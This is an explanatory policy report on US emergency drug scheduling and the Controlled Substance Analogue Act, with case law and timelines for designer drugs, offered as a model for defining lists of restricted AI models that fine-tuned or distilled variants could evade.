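# Emergency scheduling and analogue laws for designer drugs as a model for lists of restricted AI models

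## What is a drug schedule, and why did naming drugs one by one stop working?

A drug schedule is an official list of substances that share one set of legal controls. In the United States, the schedules are part of the Controlled Substances Act (CSA), which Congress passed in 1970 to replace nearly all earlier federal drug laws. The CSA mostly covers only the drugs named in its schedules, and making or selling those without permission is a crime. From the late 1970s, chemists got around the law by altering the molecules of listed drugs and selling the results, and Congress has been revising the law in response ever since. Governments and companies that restrict powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models now face a similar drafting problem, because models also come in variants.

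### The five schedules

The schedules run from I to V, and a lower number means tighter control. To put a drug in Schedule I, the government has to find that people are very likely to abuse it, that it has no accepted medical use in the United States, and that it is not accepted as safe even under a doctor's supervision. Heroin and LSD are in Schedule I. Drugs in the other four schedules do have accepted medical uses, and the risk of abuse and dependence falls as the number rises. Fentanyl, a synthetic painkiller that surgeons use as an anaesthetic, is in Schedule II, while cough medicines with a little codeine are in Schedule V, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Cocaine is also in Schedule II because it has an accepted medical use. Congress left alcohol and tobacco out of the Act.

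A drug's schedule determines what anyone who handles it must do. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) gives the fullest account. Every person or firm that makes, distributes or dispenses a scheduled drug must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Department of Justice agency that runs the system. Patients do not have to register. Registrants must count their stock every two years, record each transfer, report suspicious orders and allow inspections. Doctors must store the drugs in a locked cabinet, while manufacturers must keep anything in Schedules I and II in a safe, steel cabinet or vault. The DEA also sets yearly quotas on how much of the Schedule I and II drugs the industry may produce. The aim is a closed system, in which a registered person is responsible for the drug at every step until it reaches a patient or is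 destroyed. Schedule I drugs may be used only in federally approved research. People who trade outside the system face heavy fines and long prison terms under the Act's trafficking provisions.

All of these CSA requirements, including registration, quotas and vaults, apply only to scheduled substances.

### How a drug gets onto a list

Either Congress or the DEA can add a drug to a schedule. Congress does it by passing a statute, and it may do so immediately and without any scientific findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025). Congress has done this only occasionally, for example when it added anabolic steroids to Schedule III in 1990. The DEA has made most changes since 1970, using a power that the Act gives to the Attorney General.

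The DEA's ordinary route is slow by design. O'Connor (1991), in *Daniel Touby et ux. v. United States*, a unanimous Supreme Court opinion, described the steps. The agency must first ask the Department of Health and Human Services for a scientific and medical evaluation, together with a recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prepares it. If the answer is that the drug should stay off the schedules, the matter ends there, since the DEA cannot override a negative recommendation. The agencies have to consider eight factors:

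- the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
- the scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect
- the state of scientific knowledge about it
- the history and current pattern of abuse
- the scope, duration and significance of abuse
- the risk to public health
- how far it causes psychic or physiological dependence
- whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on a schedule

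The DEA then makes the formal findings that the chosen schedule requires, publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and offers a hearing. Anyone harmed by the final rule can challenge it in a federal court of appeals.

These safeguards make sense for a decision that creates a crime. They suit a drug with a track record, such as a prescription sedative that has been diverted to illegal sale for years. But for a compound that a chemist first made last spring, most of the evidence does not exist, and nobody has run a trial. Two of the eight factors, the pattern of abuse and its scope, cannot be assessed until people start taking the drug.

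O'Connor cited a 1984 Senate report's estimate that scheduling takes 6 to 12 months after officials identify a dangerous new drug. The Congressional Research Service now writes that the process can take years. The DEA announced in September 2011 that it meant to ban the stimulant methylone temporarily, and the permanent rule followed in April 2013.

### What one methyl group can do

In the last week of December 1979, two men in Orange County, California, died with every sign of a heroin overdose, but they had no heroin in their bodies. Henderson (1988), in *Designer Drugs*, counted fifteen such deaths by the end of 1980. Dealers had sold the victims a powder as "China White", a street name for fine Southeast Asian heroin. The DEA's chemists eventually identified the active ingredient as alpha-methylfentanyl.

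Alpha-methylfentanyl differs from fentanyl, a molecule of 53 atoms, by a single substitution. A methyl group (a carbon atom carrying three hydrogens) replaces one hydrogen atom on the short link between two of fentanyl's rings. Fentanyl dulls pain and causes euphoria by binding to opiate receptors, the same proteins on nerve cells through which heroin acts. The extra methyl group leaves in place the contacts between molecule and receptor that make the drug bind. The new drug had nearly the same pharmacology as fentanyl and, by Henderson's figures, twice the potency. Fentanyl was on Schedule II, but alpha-methylfentanyl was legally a different substance and was not on any schedule. A Californian official remarked that a person could have carried a shopping bag full of it past the police.

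A small change to a drug's structure can also make it inactive or far more potent. Benzylfentanyl, which has one carbon fewer in that same link, has no narcotic activity. Moving the methyl group onto a neighbouring ring gives 3-methylfentanyl, one form of which is about 6,000 times as potent as morphine, compared with roughly 200 times for fentanyl. Drugs with similar structures often have similar effects, but their lethal doses are hard to predict from structure.

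Underground chemists could make a new drug cheaply, while identifying and listing it could take the government many months. Shafer (2009), in *Designer Drugs*, a magazine article first printed in March 1985, reported that less than $500 worth of chemicals and equipment could produce a cup of China White worth $2 million on the black market. Recipes were often in the open literature. The DEA's laboratory began with a few samples, the largest lighter than an aspirin tablet. It extracted about a milligram of the active ingredient and at first named the wrong compound. It disclosed the right one in January 1981, and the listing took effect on 22 September 1981, some 21 months after the first deaths.

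The chemist could also skip the evidence-gathering that slowed the government, which had to study each substance separately. A seller needed only one variant that worked and could test each one by selling it. *Statement of Joseph T. Rannazzisi* (2013), DEA testimony to a Senate caucus, described the users of these early drugs as unknowing test subjects.

### The first designer drugs

While the listing of alpha-methylfentanyl was pending, the DEA tried to predict which drugs would follow it. Chemists already knew of more than 200 relatives of fentanyl, so the agency's laboratory synthesised the 26 that seemed most likely to appear next. "The next one we saw wasn't one of them," one of its chemists told Shafer. In May 1981 the Los Angeles police seized a package of para-fluorofentanyl, which differs from fentanyl by a single fluorine atom and had never appeared in a scientific journal. Because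 the drug was legal, the police had to let its owners go, and would have had to return it if the owners had asked.

More variants followed, and by the time Henderson published in 1988, his laboratory had identified over ten of them, along with 110 fentanyl deaths. Both Henderson and a DEA chemist thought the impurities in China White pointed to one maker. If they were right, a single competent chemist had produced new variants faster than the DEA could ban them for about five years.

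In a second case, a powder called "new heroin" reached users around San Jose in 1982. It contained MPPP, an unlisted relative of the painkiller meperidine (sold as Demerol), and MPTP, a by-product that forms when the chemist uses too much heat or acid. MPTP destroys the brain cells that fail in Parkinson's disease. Seven people, most of them far too young for that illness, became rigid and barely able to speak. The sheriff's office found the probable source, a house that had received enough raw materials for hundreds of thousands of doses, but could not get a search warrant because making a meperidine-like drug broke no law. A deputy used a fire inspection to get inside instead.

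Shafer credits Henderson, a pharmacologist at the University of California at Davis, with the phrase "designer drug". Newspapers soon applied it to almost any synthetic drug, and Henderson tried to narrow its meaning. He defined a designer drug as one that a chemist makes from common chemicals, that escapes control because of its unique structure, and that dealers market skilfully under an attractive name.

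The fentanyl variants faded from California after 1985, for reasons Henderson could not explain, but the method stayed in use. When synthetic imitations of cannabis spread around 2010, much of the manufacturing had moved to laboratories abroad and the volume was far larger. Rannazzisi reported in September 2013 that 18 of these compounds were under control and that the DEA knew of more than 75 others that were not. The same thing happened with stimulants. The DEA listed mephedrone in October 2011, and by 2013 Rannazzisi was describing a shift to drugs such as 4-MEC, which is mephedrone with one extra carbon atom and two extra hydrogens. 4-MEC did not reach Schedule I until March 2014, according to the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Synthetic Drugs*. Both drugs are cathinones, relatives of the stimulant in khat leaves, and *The newest cathinone derivatives as designer drugs*,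 a review of the chemistry, calls the scope for further changes to that family "virtually limitless".

### Four repairs

Legislators have tried, or at least drafted, four solutions. They can list drugs faster, as Congress did in 1984 when it let the DEA place a drug in Schedule I temporarily before the full evaluation. They can test for similarity, as Congress did in 1986 with a law that treats an unlisted drug as a listed one if the two are substantially similar. They can control every substance that fits a chemical pattern, as the US has done with relatives of fentanyl since 2018. Or they can define drugs by their effect on the body, as an unsuccessful 2019 bill would have done for all drugs that activate the main opioid receptor.

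### AI models and the same difficulty

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends largely on its weights, the many numbers that the developer sets by training the program on data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers of hosted models keep the weights on their own machines and answer requests over the internet, so they can refuse a user. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies.

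Fine-tuning and distillation are two cheap ways to make one model from another. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost, and produces a variant with different weights. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. It passes on abilities without copying weights, so a person can attempt it with a hosted model too.

An access tier is a level of restriction that determines who may use a model and on what conditions. One tier might be open to the public and another only to security researchers the developer has vetted. Models that can find and exploit software flaws are obvious candidates for a restricted tier, since the same skill can help engineers repair a system or intruders break into it.

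The simplest way to define such a tier is to list the models in it. But a model's name provides less information than a drug's, because a chemical name specifies the structure of the molecule, whereas a developer can give any name to any set of weights. A fine-tuned variant of a listed model, or a smaller model distilled from it, may keep the ability that got the original listed without being on the list itself.

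## How does temporary scheduling work, and how fast is it?

Temporary scheduling, which Congress created in 1984, lets the DEA place a drug in Schedule I without the health department's full evaluation. The agency then has up to three years to finish a permanent listing. The formal steps now take about six months. In two recent cases, the DEA did not begin these steps until 11 and 17 months after each drug first turned up in the United States, so users could buy each one for well over a year before any federal order named it.

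### The steps in section 811(h)

Section 811(h) of title 21 of the U.S. Code contains the power to schedule a drug temporarily. The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025), a temporary order on seven synthetic opioids, sets out what the agency has to do to use it.

The DEA must find that listing the drug is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". It considers three of the eight factors that govern an ordinary listing: the history and current pattern of abuse, the scope, duration and significance of abuse, and the risk to public health. It also considers evidence of smuggling or secret manufacture. Congress left out the factors that call for settled science, such as the state of knowledge about the drug and how far it causes dependence. Because the DEA must still consider how the drug is abused and how widely, its evidence comes largely from police laboratories,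 hospitals and autopsies.

The agency must also write to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025) explains that the agency must consider the department's comments, but that they do not bind it as they can in an ordinary listing. For the seven opioids, the department replied after 35 days that there were no approved medicines or clinical trial applications for any of them and that it had no objection.

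The DEA then publishes a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and gives its grounds. It must wait at least 30 days after both the notice and the letter before issuing the order. The public has no formal chance to comment, because the DEA regards the scheduling action as an order, not a rule.

The order takes effect the day it is published, and it can place a drug only in Schedule I. Anyone who holds the drug must have a DEA registration or surrender their stock, and unauthorized possession becomes a crime. Firms already registered get 30 days to bring their labels, inventories and records into compliance.

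Finally, the order expires. Congress originally limited it to one year, plus up to six months if the DEA had started permanent proceedings. The Synthetic Drug Abuse Prevention Act of 2012 doubled both periods, to two years plus up to one more.

An order covers the drug it names, as well as that drug's salts and isomers (molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement). 3-MMC, for example, is mephedrone with one methyl group moved a single place around the ring. The DEA first listed it by name in December 2023, but dates its control to July 2012 because mephedrone was already in Schedule I. The DEA's *Scheduling Actions* (2025), a chronological list of changes to the schedules since 1971, has seven entries of this kind. 4-MEC has one more carbon atom than mephedrone, so it is not an isomer of it, and the DEA needed a new order to control it.

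### Can anyone challenge a temporary order?

Section 811(h) lets an official create a crime within weeks, and defendants soon challenged it. The DEA had proposed an ordinary listing for MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, in July 1984. It then used the new power to ban the drug from 1 July 1985 while the slower process continued. In *United States v. Spain* (1987), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the temporary listing was invalid because of how the government had used the power, but it did not strike down the power itself.

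Congress gave the power to schedule drugs temporarily to the Attorney General, who passed it to the head of the DEA. That transfer was disputed, and the Department of Justice was still defending it when *Touby v. United States* reached the Supreme Court in 1991.

Daniel and Lyrissa Touby made 4-methylaminorex, a stimulant with the street name Euphoria. The DEA had temporarily listed it on 15 October 1987, and agents found a working laboratory in the couple's home while the listing was in force. The Toubys argued that Congress cannot delegate the power to define crimes. Under the Constitution, Congress may leave decisions to the executive if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, and the Toubys wanted a stricter standard for criminal law.

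Justice O'Connor's opinion did not settle whether a stricter standard exists, because section 811(h) would meet it. The Attorney General must find an imminent hazard, consider the three factors, give notice, wait 30 days and consider the health department's comments. O'Connor also counted the usual findings for Schedule I among the limits, including the finding that the drug has no accepted medical use. But in its 2025 order on the seven opioids, the DEA wrote that section 811(h) does not require it to consider medical use, although it found that none of the seven had any.

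The Toubys also objected that the statute bars courts from reviewing temporary orders. O'Connor read the bar as covering only challenges taken straight to an appeals court, so a defendant can still argue in a criminal trial that the order is invalid. Justice Marshall, in a separate opinion that Justice Blackmun joined, called this opportunity essential to the result.

This protects defendants but does little for a researcher or company that wants to work with the drug lawfully, because they would have to break the order before they could challenge it. Permanent rules are easier to challenge. Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist, directly challenged MDMA's permanent listing in another appeals court and won, and the drug was off the schedules for eight weeks in early 1988 until the DEA listed it again.

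### How often the DEA has used it

The DEA's chronological list includes 46 temporary orders up to 17 November 2025, with none from 1995 to 2001 or from 2004 to 2010.

| Period | Temporary orders | Drugs named |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 7 | 17 |
| 1992–1994 | 4 | 4 |
| 2002–2003 | 3 | 5 |
| 2011–2019 | 24 | 74 |
| 2020–November 2025 | 8 | 31 |
| **Total** | **46** | **131** |

The first orders dealt with a backlog of drugs that had appeared years earlier. MPPP went into Schedule I in August 1985, three years after it reached users around San Jose. Para-fluorofentanyl followed in March 1986, nearly five years after the Los Angeles seizure.

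The busiest stretch came much later, between July 2015 and 1 February 2018, when the DEA issued eight orders naming 17 relatives of fentanyl. Five days after the eighth, it temporarily listed the whole class instead of naming individual drugs, which is why one order in the table names no drug. Since 2020, 19 of the 31 newly named drugs have been nitazenes, a family of opioids that a Swiss company first made in the 1950s and never turned into a medicine.

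These counts measure the DEA's activity and are a poor measure of its success. The DEA issues more orders when more new drugs appear, and it can put one drug or ten in a single order. It was still using the power in June 2026, when it gave notice that it intended to list O-desmethyltramadol, a compound the body makes from the painkiller tramadol (DEA, 2026).

### Two drugs from first sample to ban

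Isotonitazene was the first nitazene that the DEA listed temporarily. N-desethyl etonitazene is one of the seven opioids in the October 2025 order.

| Step | Isotonitazene | N-desethyl etonitazene |
|---|---|---|
| First detection in the US | April 2019 | November 2023 |
| Letter to the health department | 2 March 2020 | 15 April 2025 |
| Notice of intent | 18 June 2020 | 26 June 2025 |
| Temporary order takes effect | 20 August 2020 | 15 October 2025 |
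| Permanent listing takes effect | 6 December 2021 | Temporary order runs to 15 October 2027 |

The first US record of isotonitazene is a seizure of 1.6 grams by customs officers in California, according to the DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2020). The temporary scheduling order came 16 months later. The gap was 23 months for N-desethyl etonitazene, which Krotulski, Becker and colleagues reported in *N-Desethyl Etonitazene* (2023) soon after its first US detection.

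Most of that time passed before the DEA took any formal step. About eleven months passed between the isotonitazene seizure and the letter to the health department, and about seventeen months in the other case. No statute sets a deadline for this stage. Laboratories have to identify the substance and obtain a reference sample for comparison, and the agency then has to collect enough cases to support its finding.

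The formal stage also took much longer than the law requires. If the DEA sent the letter and published the notice on the same day, it could issue an order 30 days later. The DEA took 171 days from letter to order for isotonitazene and 183 days for N-desethyl etonitazene. For N-desethyl etonitazene, the June notice, also in the DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025), allowed an order from 28 July, and the DEA issued it 79 days later. The wait was similar for an earlier batch of seven nitazenes. The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2021) gave notice of that batch on 7 December 2021, and the order came 126 days later. A faster agency could therefore save several months without a change in the law.

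These delays compare poorly with the old ones. The Senate estimated that ordinary scheduling took 6 to 12 months, and alpha-methylfentanyl took 21 months without any emergency power. The comparison is rough, because one delay is measured from a first seizure and another from a first death, and two nitazenes are a small sample. Even so, temporary scheduling mainly shortens the evaluation, and in these two cases detection and case-building took more of the time.

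When the DEA issued its order on isotonitazene, it knew of 19 deaths in which laboratories had found the drug. The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2021) later reported at least 48 such deaths between August 2019 and July 2020, all before the order took effect. Many of the dead had taken other drugs too, so isotonitazene may not have caused every death. Some governments acted sooner than the DEA. By May 2020, Ohio and Wisconsin had passed emergency controls, as had several European countries under their own laws.

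The DEA listed isotonitazene permanently under a treaty obligation, so it never began the full process that the temporary order was meant to allow time for. In April 2021 the United Nations drug commission voted to add the drug to the 1961 treaty on narcotic drugs, which obliges member states to control whatever the commission lists. The CSA lets the DEA schedule such drugs without the ordinary findings or procedure. The DEA (2026) relied partly on the same treaty when it permanently listed two other nitazenes in February 2026, only six months after listing them temporarily.

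### What the expiry date does

A temporary order rests on thin evidence, so some orders will be mistakes. The DEA's list includes an example from the first year of the power, an order that banned eight relatives of fentanyl from 29 November 1985. A year later, the agency extended the ban on six of them and let it lapse for benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl.

The DEA gave no reason in its list, but for benzylfentanyl the likely reason is its lack of narcotic activity. If so, the agency had mistakenly banned an inactive compound for a year because it looked like fentanyl. The ban then ended without anyone having to file a petition or win a lawsuit.

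In September 2002, the DEA temporarily scheduled TFMPP, a synthetic drug, in the same order as the stimulant BZP. By March 2004 the agency had finished the permanent scheduling process for both drugs. BZP stayed in Schedule I, and TFMPP came off the schedules.

A drug can also drop off the schedule because a deadline passes, even though the government still wants to ban it. Beta-hydroxy-3-methylfentanyl was one of the six drugs whose temporary scheduling the DEA extended in 1986. The extension ran out on 29 May 1987, before the agency had finished the permanent rule, and the drug was on no schedule until 8 January 1988.

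The longer limits of 2012 make such gaps less likely, but the DEA has used nearly all the time they allow. It temporarily listed three synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the active ingredient of cannabis, on 16 May 2013, and made the listings permanent five days before the three-year limit expired. It temporarily listed ten cathinones, including 4-MEC, in March 2014, and made those listings permanent six days before the deadline. Under the original limit of 18 months, all thirteen drugs would have become legal again unless the DEA had worked faster or prosecutors could use some other law. The pace has not changed much since. The DEA (2026) permanently listed CUMYL-PEGACLONE, another synthetic cannabinoid, on 13 May 2026, 29 months after the temporary order.

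### What the DEA needs before it can act

Temporary scheduling applies to a drug that chemists have already identified and that people are already taking. A chemist has to establish the drug's exact structure because the order names a molecule. There also has to be some evidence of abuse, since two of the three factors concern only abuse.

The DEA needs little evidence that a drug is in circulation. By May 2025, police laboratories had reported 114 samples of N-desethyl etonitazene from 14 states, but only four samples of 5-methyl etodesnitazene, all from one state. The second drug had also appeared in six toxicology cases. The DEA cited no toxicology cases for ethyleneoxynitazene. It relied on 14 laboratory reports, a few identifications in its own database, and tests suggesting that the drug acts on the body much as etonitazene, a Schedule I opioid, does. The agency can thus infer some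 of a drug's harm from pharmacology, but it still needs evidence of circulation, so it could not use this power to list in advance the kind of variants that its chemists tried to predict in 1981.

The process also starts again for each new molecule. N-desethyl isotonitazene is isotonitazene with two carbon atoms and four hydrogen atoms removed, so the isomer clause does not cover it. An American monitoring programme first reported it in December 2022, a year after the permanent ban on isotonitazene took effect. CFSRE (2023), the forensic research centre behind the programme, put the drug's potency in laboratory tests at about 20 times that of fentanyl. The temporary order, the DEA's *Placement of N-Desethyl Isotonitazene and N-Piperidinyl Etonitazene in Schedule I* (2024), took effect on 29 July 2024, about 19 months after the first report.

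## How does the Analogue Act decide that an unlisted drug counts as a listed one?

The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 (the Analogue Act) leaves the decision to a jury. Prosecutors must convince jurors that the unlisted drug is "substantially similar" in structure and effect to a drug in Schedule I or II, and that the seller meant people to consume it. They must also show what the seller knew about the drug. No agency has to act first, so the Act can apply to a new drug on its first day of sale. But nobody can be certain that a drug is an analogue until a jury decides, and another jury may disagree.

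### The definition

Section 802(32) of title 21 defines a controlled substance analogue in three clauses. The government's lawyers in a 2015 Supreme Court case, Verrilli, Caldwell and colleagues, in *Brief for the United States*, quote them in full. In slightly simpler words, they are:

- (i) the drug's chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II
- (ii) its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect on the central nervous system is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of a drug in Schedule I or II
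- (iii) a particular person represents or intends it to have such an effect

Under section 813, federal law treats an analogue as a Schedule I drug "to the extent intended for human consumption", even if the drug it resembles is in Schedule II. An illicit analogue of fentanyl therefore gets stricter treatment than fentanyl. The definition of an analogue excludes drugs already on a schedule, medicines that the FDA has approved, and drugs under authorised investigation.

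Clause (iii) lets prosecutors rely on a seller's sales talk instead of pharmacology. The words about human consumption protect ordinary chemicals, such as industrial solvents that a few people swallow to get high. They are also why so many packets of designer drugs carry the label "not for human consumption". Despite the label, jurors can consider how the seller expected customers to use the product. One supplier of "bath salts", a street name for synthetic stimulants, asked a shopkeeper on a recorded call whether her customers wanted them for aromatherapy or were "putting it directly on a burner".

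### "And" or "or"

The statute has an "or" before clause (iii) and no "and" between the clauses, so on a literal reading, a drug that meets any one of them is an analogue. The law would then cover an inactive relative of fentanyl, such as benzylfentanyl, because of its structure alone, and would cover a drug chemically unrelated to anything on the schedules because of its effect. On the narrower reading, a drug must meet clause (i) and either (ii) or (iii).

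Most courts have adopted the narrower reading, although some did so without giving reasons. *United States v. Roberts* (2004), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, surveys the earlier rulings. The Third Circuit had analyzed the text and legislative history at length before requiring similarity in both structure and effect. The Eleventh Circuit had expressly declined to choose, and the Fifth had once stated the test with "or" and no discussion. In Roberts's case, the government argued for "or" before the trial judge, lost, and did not appeal that ruling, so the Second Circuit assumed that "and" was right.

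The dispute has since faded. Verrilli and colleagues told the Supreme Court that the government did not contest the narrower reading, and the Second Circuit's 2018 decision in *United States v. Demott* defines an analogue as a drug similar in both structure and effect. A June 2025 summary by the Congressional Research Service still uses "or" between the two requirements, as the statute's literal text does, but prosecutors in most federal courts have to prove both.

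### A worked case: alpha-PVP and MDPV

MDPV is a stimulant that sellers marketed as bath salts until the DEA temporarily listed it in October 2011. Michael Lane had been working with a Phoenix firm that put MDPV in a product called "Eight Ballz Bath Salts". After the listing, he looked for a replacement chemical, according to the DEA's *Federal Jury Convicts Tempe Designer Drug Manufacturer/Distributor* (2013). Prosecutors charged him over MDPV, as an analogue, and over two related unlisted drugs, including alpha-PVP.

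The fullest record of the scientific argument about alpha-PVP comes from another prosecution, of three men in Vermont. In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Sessions described the testimony each side's experts were prepared to give a jury.

The government's chemist, Thomas DiBerardino, started with the skeleton that alpha-PVP and MDPV share, phenethylamine, which is a ring of carbon atoms with a short chain leading to a nitrogen atom. Both drugs have an oxygen atom at the same place on that skeleton and carbon groups attached at the same two positions. The only difference he found was an extra group of three atoms on MDPV's ring, one carbon and two oxygen. The government's pharmacologist, Ambuja Bale, concluded, mainly from animal studies, that alpha-PVP stimulates the nervous system much as MDPV does.

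Nicholas Cozzi, for the defence, answered that flat drawings don't show large differences in three-dimensional shape. He thought alpha-PVP was closer to pyrovalerone, a stimulant in Schedule V, whereas an analogue has to resemble a drug in Schedule I or II. He also noted that nobody had compared alpha-PVP and MDPV in clinical studies of humans, and that MDPV was, according to anecdotal reports, at least 6 to 12 times as potent. He and another defence expert, Joseph Bono, said that scientists have no agreed meaning for "substantially similar".

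Judge Sessions refused to dismiss the charge or to exclude the government's experts. He wrote that courts give "substantially similar" its everyday meaning, and that a jury can decide when experts disagree about how similar two drugs are. The Act could apply to alpha-PVP even though the drug dated from a 1967 patent, because Congress did not limit the Act to newly invented drugs.

One of the three, Brett Lawton, then pleaded guilty while keeping the right to appeal, so no jury weighed this evidence against him. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Lawton* in January 2019. It held that the Act requires no particular kind of evidence, and that an expert report like DiBerardino's is enough for a jury to find similarity.

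A jury in Arizona convicted Lane in 2013. He had wanted to make the pyrovalerone argument too, but the trial judge excluded it as irrelevant and confusing, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Lane* (2015). Nothing in the statute lets a defendant avoid liability by showing that the drug is even closer to one in Schedule V, so a drug that meets the statutory test is an analogue whatever it most resembles. The Ninth Circuit also approved testimony from drug users who had compared the effects of Lane's products with those of cocaine and methamphetamine, provided that prosecutors tied the comparison to the listed drugs in the case.

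### What the seller has to know

The CSA punishes people who deal in controlled drugs "knowingly or intentionally". Applying those words to an analogue is awkward, because the drug's legal status depends on a comparison that the seller may never have made.

The Supreme Court took up the problem in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden supplied bath salts to a video rental shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, for $15 a gram. In calls with the shop's owner that investigators recorded, he described one product as "the replacement for the MDPV" and compared others to cocaine and crystal meth, according to Verrilli and colleagues. At his trial, McFadden asked the judge to tell jurors they could convict only if he knew the drugs' chemical structures were substantially similar to those of listed drugs. The judge declined, and on 10 January 2013 the jury found him guilty on all nine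 counts, according to the trial court's *Memorandum Opinion*.

The government argued that McFadden did not need to know any chemistry, as long as he knew he was dealing with a regulated or illegal drug. The Supreme Court sent the case back and held that prosecutors can prove knowledge in two ways. They can show that the defendant knew the law controlled the drug, under either the CSA or the Analogue Act, even if he could not have named the drug. Or they can show that he knew the structure and effect that make it an analogue, even if he believed it was legal.

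Prosecutors usually prove that a seller knew the drug was controlled by pointing to furtive behaviour. McFadden, for example, had emailed one customer that a product line called Green Valley Oils was "a front for the hardball", Hardball being one of his brands. Prosecutors can instead prove that the seller knew the features that make the drug an analogue, which suits cases against a chemist or anyone who studied the molecule before ordering it. A shop assistant who honestly believed the packets were legal incense should not be convicted under either rule.

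### The fair-notice problem

Under the Fifth Amendment, a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loosely written that police, prosecutors and juries can apply it as they please. A similarity test gives sellers much less notice than a list in which they can look the drug up. The Seventh Circuit upheld the Act in 2005 but conceded that a defendant cannot know for certain beforehand whether a drug is an analogue.

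The vagueness argument succeeded in *United States v. Forbes* (1992), where a federal trial court in Colorado held that the Act was too vague to apply to AET. Prosecutors had compared the drug with the listed hallucinogens DMT and DET. In *United States v. Carlson* (Logan, 1996), a case about MDMA, the Eleventh Circuit explained why the result did not carry over to other drugs. The government in *Forbes* had conceded that chemists did not agree about AET, and the judge believed that the Act required no proof of knowledge. In contrast, nobody disputed that MDMA resembles MDA, a drug already in Schedule I. By 2002 AET was itself in Schedule I, and in *United States v. Klecker* (2002), in the Eastern District of Virginia, prosecutors treated another drug, AMT, as an analogue of it.

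In *Roberts*, the Second Circuit gave the most careful answer to the vagueness argument. A New York health food shop was allegedly selling 1,4-butanediol, an industrial solvent, for people to take. Prosecutors called it an analogue of GHB, a sedative in Schedule I. The chemists on both sides agreed on the facts. By the court's count, the molecules differ by two atoms, since 1,4-butanediol has two hydrogen atoms where GHB has an oxygen. That difference makes 1,4-butanediol a straight alcohol molecule and GHB an acid that folds over on itself. The body converts 1,4-butanediol into GHB after someone swallows it.

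The defence chemists thought the difference between an alcohol and an acid was fundamental. DiBerardino, who also testified in this case, said it affected the drugs' properties but not their structure. The trial judge dismissed the charges, reasoning that a layperson could not judge similarity if chemists could not agree on a method. The judge also noted that ten natural substances seemed about as similar to GHB as the drug in this case, and that none of them had led to a prosecution.

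The Second Circuit reversed, but it rejected both of the simple rules that the government offered. Similar drawings of two molecules are not always enough, because changing one or two atoms can transform what a molecule does. Conversion in the body might not be enough either, since by then the drug is GHB and no longer merely similar to it. But 1,4-butanediol both resembles GHB in drawings and turns into it in the body, and together those facts made this an easy case, whatever the experts thought. Nobody had shown that the natural substances turn into GHB or act like it. This reasoning works well for 1,4-butanediol but gives little help with a drug like alpha-PVP, which does not turn into a listed drug.

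Other courts have been less exacting. In the *Klecker* appeal in 2003, the Fourth Circuit upheld the Act in a case comparing a hallucinogen called "Foxy" with DET. The court accepted that experts can disagree about whether two structures are substantially similar, but it did not think this made the law void. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers later argued in its brief supporting McFadden, *McFadden v. United States*, that the appeals courts were applying several markedly different tests.

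Courts disagree about whether a drug's effect can be evidence of its structure. In *United States v. Makkar* (2015), the trial judge had allowed jurors to infer a similar structure from a similar effect. Neil Gorsuch, then a Tenth Circuit judge, held that this error was serious enough to overturn the verdict, since two drugs can feel alike and have unrelated structures. The Seventh and Eighth Circuits do let effect count towards structure. If effect can prove structure, clause (i) adds very little and the Act comes close to covering any drug that acts like a listed one. Gorsuch also remarked that the meaning of a "substantially similar" structure remains an open question, though he did not have to answer it.

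After *Johnson v. United States* (2015), defendants had a new argument against the Analogue Act. In *Johnson*, the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law for vagueness because it made judges imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how risky it was. Justin Larson, who was serving life for distributing an analogue that killed someone, argued that the Analogue Act was just as indefinite. The Fourth Circuit gave the usual reply in *United States v. Larson* (2018), that jurors under the Act compare two real molecules and don't have to imagine anything. Larson had raised the point too late to get a full review, and the court said it might deserve one in another case. The Eighth Circuit rejected the same argument outright the next year in *United States v. Palmer*, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage (2019). The Second Circuit added in *Demott* that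 many legal standards can't be expressed as a number.

The courts' strongest reply is the knowledge requirement, because it protects sellers who make honest mistakes. It is less useful to someone who wants to know in advance whether a product is legal.

### XLR-11: one drug and two verdicts

Burton Ritchie and Benjamin Galecki ran Zencense, a company that made smokable synthetic cannabinoids. In 2024 they asked the Supreme Court to strike down the Act as applied to their product. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by their lawyers Felman, Yanes and Breslow, gives the defendants' account, with citations to the trial record. The industry used a compound called JWH-018 until the government listed it on 1 March 2011, then moved to AM-2201. By the time Congress listed AM-2201 in July 2012, many firms were already using XLR-11.

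Agents searched Zencense's Nevada warehouse that same month. In response, Ritchie invited a DEA agent to his Florida office and handed over samples and laboratory reports. The agent had never heard of XLR-11 and told Ritchie that he seemed to be taking steps to stay within the law. Prosecutors later charged both men with selling an analogue of JWH-018.

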